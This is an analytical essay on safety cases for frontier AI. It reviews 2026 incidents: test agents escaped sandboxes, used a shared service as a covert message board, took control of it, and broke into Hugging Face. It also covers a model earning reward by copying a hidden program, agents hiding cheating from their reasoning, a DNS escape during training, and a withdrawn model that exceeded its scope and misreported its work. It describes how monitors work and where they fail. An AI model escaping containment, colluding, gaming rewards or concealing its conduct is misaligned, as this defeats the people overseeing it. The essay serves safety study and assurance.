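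### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. An internal research model did most of the break-in, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers were already using, also took part. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability.

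The incident therefore disproves the assumption that the tests were contained, but not claims about the product that customers used. OpenAI reports preliminary experiments in which its production instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. A safety case that starts on the day of release would omit the hazard of uncontained tests, because it arose while OpenAI was gathering evidence for release decisions.

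The agents also used a shared software service as a message board, where they left each other requests, tools and passwords. Their attempts at the test were therefore not independent trials, which the rule of three requires.

Another assumption was that the company would notice. It had several chances, according to OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission |
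| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the test but decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the software service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet by another route |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
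| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alarm about other activity by the agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. The table suggests that alarms alone would not have been enough. Let c be the share of activity that a monitor covers, a the chance that it raises an alarm about a failure it covers, and s the chance that somebody then acts in time. The chance of stopping a failure is

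$$c \times a \times s.$$

If c and a are both 90% but staff act on only half of the alarms, the result is about 40%. In July, c was zero for OpenAI's monitors of misaligned behaviour because the company was not running them during these tests, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports. Ordinary security tools did raise alarms, but the problem there was s, the staff's response to them.

OpenAI later used AI to review records of millions of training and testing runs. The company found that cheating and attempts to break out of a task's limits had both increased during the training that produced the research model. Some of this behavior had earned the model a reward. In one case, an agent that was supposed to reproduce a hidden program found a way to copy it instead and received full credit.

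The review also showed when the agents misbehaved. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A low average failure rate can hide a contrast like this. If the grid agent has only received requests it could fulfil, its clean log is poor evidence about what it would do with a repair that can't pass the tests.

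### Other refutations in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less dramatic surprise with a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. Limited use inside the company exposed failures that the existing tests had missed, contrary to the assumption that they covered how such a persistent model would behave. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. This is a good example of retrospective evaluation working as intended, because the model still had few users.

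Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also admitted, in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, but they dated back to April. Its test environments had been misconfigured, so the assumption that they matched their descriptions was wrong. In a safety argument written in June, Anthropic could have sincerely claimed that no model had attacked an outside organisation during testing, and the claim would have been false.

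The same assumption failed at Irregular, a firm that tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration gave the models internet access in a test that was supposed to have none. In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that block dangerous requests. With the network open, the testers relied on the agents to stay within the exercise, but a safety case is supposed to establish that kind of good behaviour rather than assume it.

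Each of these incidents refutes a universal claim such as "our test environments are isolated". They are much less useful for estimating how often containment fails, because we don't know how many comparable tests the companies ran or how many breaches nobody has found.

### Replaying the July records

METR had advised Anthropic to test its monitors on known incidents, and OpenAI did this with the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 October 2026, it described replaying the recorded behaviour through its improved monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. During the actual incident, OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July.

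The system works in stages, according to NDTV Profit. First, simple classifiers look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and if it finds something worrying, an AI investigator reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other outside records to determine whether to alert a person. The most important training runs and employees' programming agents go directly to the AI reviewer.

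The replay is useful evidence, since a system that missed even this incident would be hard to defend. But it probably overstates how well the system would handle a new kind of incident, because its builders already knew what had happened. OpenAI states that its methods for finding such behaviour had improved "with the benefit of hindsight".

One event is also a very small sample. If a monitor catches n out of n independent incidents, the lower limit on its detection rate, with 95% confidence, is

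$$0.05^{1/n}.$$

For one incident this is 5%. For 20 it is 86%, as with the planted faults in the control room.

The replay also doesn't test how staff would respond to an alarm. OpenAI believes the alarm would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents. That may well be true, but staff also had time in June, when they traced an alarm to the same test and let the test continue. Whether they respond depends partly on how many false alarms they receive. Suppose one run in 100,000 contains an escape, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. Staff would then receive about 100 false alarms for every real one, and a tired engineer might dismiss the real one too. Replaying a single incident can't measure the false alarm rate, so the operator would also have to replay many harmless runs.

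Finally, the replay can't show whether a live agent that knows about a monitor would avoid it, because recorded agents can't react. Diario TI adds that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

### The September escape

In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. It used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

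The September escape is better evidence than the replay. The designers didn't know about it in advance, the monitor had to pick it out from everything else, and someone acted on the alarm. But as in July, an agent left its sandbox for the internet, so the case doesn't show how the monitors would handle something unfamiliar, such as an agent that quietly gives bad advice. If we count the replay as a fair trial and add the September case, two successes out of two raise the lower limit on the detection rate to only 22%.

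The sample is also biased toward failures that the monitors catch. We know about the September escape because they caught it, and we wouldn't know about an escape they missed unless somebody else noticed, as Hugging Face did in July. To estimate the monitors' detection rate, a developer needs a second way of finding failures that doesn't depend on them.

OpenAI has built a partial version of this into its system. NDTV Profit reports that the system also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the simple classifiers pass. Suppose the classifiers pass a million pieces of activity, and the reviewer examines 50,000 of them and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, fewer than about 60 of the million are bad, with 95% confidence. The limit is higher if the reviewer misses some bad cases, and the sample gives no limit for a kind of misbehaviour that the reviewer never recognises.

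Penalizing a model when a monitor flags it can also teach it to hide its cheating. OpenAI has seen agents keep cheating but stop mentioning it in their written reasoning. It therefore doesn't lower a model's reward when a monitor flags it during training, and it keeps the flagged example in the training data. This helps keep the monitor effective, but if cheating earned a high reward, training will continue to encourage it, as happened with the research model behind the July attack. A developer can fix the faulty task once it knows about the cheating, but until then it has to either tolerate open cheating or risk teaching the model to hide it.

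The grid operator would get only part of this system. NDTV Profit reports that, for customers, OpenAI doesn't routinely pass alarms to its own staff. The system can pause a conversation in some cases, and a business can have alarms sent to its own security team. Someone in the control room would therefore have to receive the alarms, understand them and have the authority to stop the agent.

### Proven in use

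Engineers sometimes accept a component because it has worked well for years, even without full evidence about how it was designed. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, calls such a component "proven in use". For this argument to hold, the component must be the same as before, or engineers must show that any differences don't matter. It must also work in much the same circumstances. Its record must be long enough to support the failure rate they claim, and good enough that dangerous failures would have appeared in it.

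The first Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen when circumstances change. Its navigation software had worked well on Ariane 4, and that record was sound, but it came from a rocket that picked up sideways speed more slowly. When Ariane 5 launched in June 1996, its faster sideways speed made a number too large for the space the program reserved for it, and the rocket was lost about 40 seconds into the launch.

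A new AI model fails the condition of sameness almost by definition. Anthropic acknowledges that even a small amount of further training can significantly change how a model behaves. It therefore asks for at least a partial new audit of nearly every new model, except after very small adjustments. For the rest of its argument, it lists circumstances in which its conclusions about Opus 4 would no longer carry over. These are some of them:

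| What the argument relies on | What would call it into question |
|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | A new model goes through at least five times as much reinforcement learning, counted in episodes |
| The audit works for models of this ability | Reasoning improves by as much as frontier models did in three months of early 2025 |
| The audit would find dangerous goals | A model that has passed an audit unexpectedly attempts something seriously harmful |
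| People can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of its behaviour in a risky setting |
| Security prevents theft of the model | A model of similar ability manages to copy its own weights out of the company |

These conditions are much better than an unexplained assurance that the new model is similar to the old one, because anyone can check afterwards whether they held. Anthropic applied them and found that the report covered Opus 4.1. But most of the numbers are judgements. No experiment shows that a model with four times as much reinforcement learning behaves like its predecessor, or that one with six times as much doesn't.

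GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the simplest form of the argument, that a customer can infer from one model's record that the next version will be at least as safe. The name suggests a minor update of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, but the new model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, and OpenAI withheld it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

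The case doesn't show that records are worthless, since most successors may be as good as their predecessors. It shows that a developer has to test each one, and that the tests can sometimes detect a decline. How much a small doubt about the successor matters is easy to calculate. Suppose the grid agent has completed a million clean tasks, which puts its failure rate below about 3 in a million. There is a 95% chance that the next version is at least as good, and a 5% chance that it fails once in 1,000 tasks. (The figures for the next version are invented.) The expected failure rate is then at most

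$$0.95 \times 0.000003 + 0.05 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000053,$$

or about 53 in a million. That is nearly 18 times the limit for the old version, and almost all of it comes from the 5% chance of a bad update. Another million clean tasks by the old version would hardly change it.

The grid agent never disabled an alarm, but it may have been unwilling to, or it may not have known how. The log looks the same in both cases, but only unwillingness carries over to a more capable successor that does know how. Anthropic's and METR's confidence in Opus 4 depended partly on its limited ability, so that part of the argument won't apply to more capable models.

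A developer should apply its chosen standard of similarity to related models' bad records as well as their good ones. A model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra took control of some of OpenAI's own systems during a test on 19 July. OpenAI emphasises that this was a distinct model with different later training, and later training does shape much of a model's behaviour. But if that difference is enough to set aside a related model's bad record, it is also enough to set aside a good one.

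The old log is still useful if the operator runs a new version of the agent alongside the old one without letting it merge anything. If the two versions make the same decision about 9,900 of 10,000 changes, and a year of service has shown that the old version was right about those, the new version was right about them too. Engineers can then focus on the remaining 100. This tests the new version on real, varied work at little risk. But its decisions don't affect the grid during the trial, so the operator won't see how it behaves after one of its own merges goes wrong.

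## Case reports: the safety cases developers have produced

Before the operator lets the new version of the agent merge anything, somebody has to combine the proof about the gate, the test results and the old log into one argument. AI developers have to make the same kind of argument for far more capable models, and none of them can prove that a frontier model behaves safely. Instead, they and the researchers who advise them have mostly published templates, guidelines and risk reports.

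### A template for cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute's 2024 template, by Goemans and colleagues, shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to make cyberattacks more dangerous. In outline, the argument looks like this:

- Deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - The system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more dangerous in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
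    - The developer has identified the important risk models, which describe who might attack, what they would attack and how the system might help.
    - For each risk model, a system that fails certain proxy tasks can't give that help.
    - The system failed those tasks in tests that would have brought out its full ability.
  - The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

For the grid, a risk model might describe a small criminal group that wants to hold the control room's computers to ransom. Experts would work out where such a group usually gets stuck, and the proxy tasks would test whether the AI model could help at those points.

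The claim about novel attacks is much harder to support, because nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Feakins and colleagues point out that the template attaches evidence directly to this claim, without an argument connecting the two. If the evidence is that the model failed 100 difficult exercises, a reader still needs a reason to believe that it couldn't invent a new method.

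The claim about novel attacks is also stronger than the top claim it supports, because it permits no risk, while the top claim permits an acceptable amount. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses a weaker kind of claim, that the chance of misuse causing more than a stated loss is at most a stated percentage. A developer could defend such a claim even if the model could help attackers slightly.

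OpenAI could not complete the template for the models that broke into Hugging Face. Once a model can carry out real attacks, its developer has to argue that safeguards contain it or that it has no tendency to attack.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls such cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

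The guidelines have three parts. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists their main headings, which the table summarises.

| Part | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Technical safeguards | Check training tasks and the programs that grade them, measure alignment, contain the model and monitor it |
| Operational guidelines | Invite objections before a run starts, get approval from senior managers, keep the ability to pause and undo a run, and list the remaining risks |
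| Investigations of misalignment incidents | Find the root cause, ask how well the company detected the problem, and publish the findings |

Several of the technical safeguards respond to earlier failures. The Indian Express reports that developers should use both people and AI agents to check training data, so that models don't earn rewards for cheating. Developers should track how often a model recognises a test and stop the run if the rate reaches a set level. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

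According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* ("OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training"), the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should each be able to veto a run. These vetoes provide less protection than they seem to if all three people read the same document from the same team. METR exposed the doubtful premise in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report by asking for details that the document didn't contain.

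In their performance reviews, the managers in charge of a run should also answer for its safety case and any incidents. This gives them a reason to be careful, but also to classify an incident as minor. It would help to count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, as thezvi suggests.

Another proposal is to pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time. This rule alone would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI's staff responded to the alarm in June but let the test continue.

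The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company. Read strictly, they would apply to the September escape, which happened during training, but not to the July break-in, which happened during a test. The same sandboxes and monitors might protect both training and testing, but a safety case supports claims only within its stated scope.

thezvi considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. That seems right. A developer could carry out every item and still lack an argument that the items together make the risk acceptable.

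### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers more of a model's life cycle. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next of three stages.

| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in sandboxes | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work | Alignment, controls in the surrounding system and live monitoring |
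| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment and controls in the surrounding system |

OpenAI relies on isolation at first because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. Its models now train without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. At the internal stage, employees can give a model access to the internet, company messages and code. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the safety argument then shifts from control towards trustworthiness.

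This shift is the hardest step to justify. The evidence about alignment comes largely from the research stage, when the model had no real access to misuse, and the reviewers have to infer from it how the model will behave once it has that access. The grid operator makes the same inference when it moves the agent from a copy of the control software to the real grid.

OpenAI can send the results of a review to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject, so final approval belongs to people who are also responsible for commercial results. A committee of the board can oversee their decision. Leadership sometimes refuses approval, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that this was partly because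 the model was not always honest about what it had done.

OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, up to 18 minutes passed after the escape before a person began a review, so detecting an escape sooner would save more time than stopping the output faster.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has published evidence for some of the claims a full safety case would need. All of it comes from the company, and much of it concerns past failures.

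| Claim | Public evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't reach the internet during training | A description of the isolation and of attempts to break it | An agent did get out in September |
| Monitors catch an escape in time | The replay of the July records and the September alarm | Only two cases |
| Staff can stop a run quickly | The 35-second figure | It doesn't include the time people take to decide |
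| Reviewers hold back badly aligned models | The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | It doesn't show that the models they approve are safe |

OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete safety case for any training run. Anthropic's sabotage risk reports come closest to a full public case, but they cover only one kind of risk and don't quantify it.

Anthropic once planned to develop a more formal "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It also said it would work towards comprehensive outside review. But Anthropic can change the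 policy at any time, so outsiders still have to trust the company.

More independent evidence about OpenAI may arrive soon. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company will give four evaluators access to its models, code, training data and staff. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

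### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, object to the basic form of most frontier safety cases. In their view, developers argue that a finished model is safe because they can't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test engines, for example against bird strikes, but those tests are only part of their safety argument, which includes the decisions they made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm.

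Feakins and colleagues want developers to start a safety case when they begin work on a system and maintain the case until they retire the system. The case would rest on risk management. Developers would identify the events that could lead to harm, assess how serious and likely these events are, control them, and keep watching for them. They would also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable.

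For an AI model, some of this would happen before training. Managers could reject a new architecture that would make the model's reasoning harder to read, even if it performed better. Engineers could change the training data or methods to limit what the model learns about weapons. Buhl and colleagues allow for such decisions by defining development to include design, training and fine-tuning, though they mainly had deployment decisions in mind.

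Feakins and colleagues also oppose writing a separate case for each stage, such as pretraining, because a decision at one stage affects the risks at another. The same objection applies to OpenAI's guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning. Checking the training tasks and graders is still a step towards the York approach, because it is meant to prevent bad behaviour rather than find it afterwards.

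The critique also questions the reason for using safety cases at all. Advocates of frontier safety cases often cite their long use in nuclear power and aviation, but this history gives little reason to expect the same benefits if developers borrow the name without the methods. The point is sound, though the history itself offers limited support, since Habli, one of the York critics, had found little firm evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

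A defender of current practice could reply that developers test the finished model because they have no other way to find out how it will behave. An aircraft engineer chooses the thickness of a turbine blade and can calculate the load it will bear. On this view, a trained model has no design in that sense, because nobody chooses its billions of weights or can calculate from the training data how it will respond to a request to switch off an alarm.

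This is true of the weights, but developers choose the data, the rewards, the tools and the access a model gets. The model behind the July attack received full credit for cheating on some of OpenAI's training tasks. An engineer could have found that fault by examining the grader, without understanding the weights, but could not have calculated how much less the model would cheat after a repair. The York approach would therefore give developers better evidence and fewer faults to look for, but they would still depend on tests to support the claim about the model's behaviour.

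Feakins and colleagues also respond to Greenblatt's worry that safety cases distort a company's reasoning. They attribute the problem to writing the case at the end of development to confirm a decision. Collecting evidence throughout should help, because some of it would exist before anyone had a release date to protect. This doesn't answer Greenblatt's other argument, that companies in a race won't wait for a strong case.

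Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended rough early work on practical grounds. He argued that mature risk management for AI could easily take decades of research, by which time most of the danger might have passed or come true. He wanted companies to adopt imperfect practices quickly and improve them, as they do with their products. If he is right, critics should focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its practices and whether it settles the open questions it lists.

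OpenAI did reasonably well by that standard in the autumn of 2026, when it revised its practices several times. But many of the revisions came after real break-ins, and aircraft engineers analyse hazards in advance partly to avoid having to learn from real incidents.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

Mylius (2025) reports in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that AI companies mostly look for hazards through expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts. He tried a more systematic method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry use it to look for unsafe interactions between parts, because a system can cause an accident even when each part works as intended.

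Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's secret code. The method has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius started from 18 hazards, such as the agent sending sensitive data outside. Turning a hazard round gives a rule, in this case that the agent must not send sensitive data outside.
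2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what feedback comes back. His diagram included employees, ordinary software and several AI models.
3. For each command, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, so that engineers can prevent it.

In the third step, the analyst goes through the same four possibilities for every command. The table shows this for one command on the grid, the control room's order to reverse a merge.

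| What could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The command doesn't come | A bad merge stays in place because the control room's displays look normal |
| The command comes when it shouldn't | The control room reverses an urgent repair |
| The time or order is wrong | The control room reverses a change that later changes depend on, and the software stops working |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The grid stays on the old version for weeks and misses a security update |

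Tests of the agent alone would find none of these. The first example also shows why the fourth step is useful. If the displays depend on software that the agent can change, the operator should give the control room a second source of information, and can decide this before anyone trains or buys an agent.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the method leads analysts to the right questions. The hazards Mylius published ten months before the July attack included an agent creating unauthorised communication channels. An analyst using the method would also have had to consider what might happen if staff received an alarm and failed to stop a test. However, the relevant lines are easy to pick out with hindsight, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have acted on them.

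The evidence that STPA prevents accidents in software is encouraging but limited. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early correction "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google made this judgement about its own work, after the incidents had happened. A stronger test for AI would have separate teams analyse the same system with and without STPA before it goes into service, then compare the problems each team found with the incidents that follow.

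No method can guarantee a complete list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that frontier systems may do things people could not have anticipated. STPA can miss such behavior because it examines only the commands in the analyst's diagram, so its third step does not cover a connection that the agent finds but nobody drew. MIRI would rather estimate the total risk of an approach and stop if the risk exceeds the benefits, but that estimate also has to include scenarios nobody has listed.

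### Confidence in a whole case

Even a careful case leaves some doubt about each of its claims, and the person who approves it needs to know how much doubt remains overall. Barrett and colleagues studied this with a small part of the cyberattack template, using Assurance 2.0, a method Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield. Its users first check whether the argument is logically sound, then judge how strongly to believe each part, and then look for what could defeat the argument.

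The fragment has seven components, and all of them have to hold. Barrett and colleagues combined the doubts in two ways. One multiplies the probabilities that the components hold, and the other adds up the probabilities that they fail. If each component has a 99.3% chance of holding, the results are almost the same:

$$0.993^7\approx 0.952,\qquad 1-7\times 0.007=0.951.$$

To be 95% confident in this seven-component fragment, a reader has to be 99.3% confident in each component. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard, especially for claims about the future, and a complete case has many more components.

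Multiplying is correct only if the doubts are independent. If each of the seven components has a 95% chance of holding, multiplying gives about a 70% chance that all of them hold. If the doubts all come from one source, such as the same unreliable test, the components all hold or all fail together, and the true figure is 95%. If no two components can fail together, the doubts add up to 35% and the true figure is 65%. Adding the doubts always gives the lowest of these figures, so it is the cautious choice, as it was for the grid agent's three claims.

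The error is more dangerous when a developer offers two arguments for the same claim and only one has to work. Barrett and colleagues suggest that diverse arguments could raise confidence, and OpenAI's layers of protection follow a similar idea. If each argument has a 10% chance of failing and the two are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each argument's doubt comes from a shared assumption, with a 5% chance of being false, that the tests resemble real use. For each argument to fail 10% of the time overall, it must fail in about 5.3% of the cases where the assumption holds. The chance that both fail is then

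$$0.05+0.95\times 0.053^2\approx 0.053.$$

That is more than five times the figure from simple multiplication. A second argument helps far more if it depends on a different assumption.

Doubt about a case also differs from risk, because a case can be wrong without causing harm. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecast. If a forecaster who predicts sunshine is wrong one time in 20, we can be 95% confident in the prediction, but a wrong forecast may mean a few clouds rather than a storm. As with a doubtful world model, the operator has to multiply the doubt by the chance of harm if the case is wrong. A 5% doubt and a 1% chance of a blackout add 1 in 2,000 to the yearly risk, five times the operator's limit. To meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, the operator would have to reduce the doubt to 1%, which for a case with seven components means about 99.86% confidence in each.

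People often disagree about such numbers, and the staff who assessed Claude Opus 4 could not agree on one. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models in place of experts in the Delphi method, in which a group of experts make estimates and revise them after seeing each other's views. Outsiders could then reproduce the estimates more easily and read the reasons for them. The estimates would not necessarily be more accurate, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

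Reviewers can probably agree more easily on what would defeat an argument. METR and Anthropic could both see that the claim about hidden reasoning was weaker if training had penalised honest reasoning, even without agreeing on how much weaker. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that people from outside the company try to find such "defeaters". Developers should then prioritise them by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. For instance, the grid operator should first check whether the agent can edit its own tests, because the check takes an afternoon and its result could undermine the whole limits claim. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought the attempt improved the case.

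### What the law requires

California, New York and the EU don't currently require frontier developers to produce a safety case. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has similar aims. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. Developers who follow a voluntary code of practice under the Act also have to justify their conclusion that the risks are acceptable. This justification comes close to a safety case, but it needn't include a claim tree or any measure of confidence.

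In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match the Californian and European rules. The framework's processes apply to released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might evade oversight. The safety cases for training runs go beyond these processes and remain voluntary.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a broader requirement, under common standards, that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI suggests that the first such test should focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards and what role governments would play.

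The company would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next token a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next level, and its developer would not have to show anything unless other evaluations detected the improvement.
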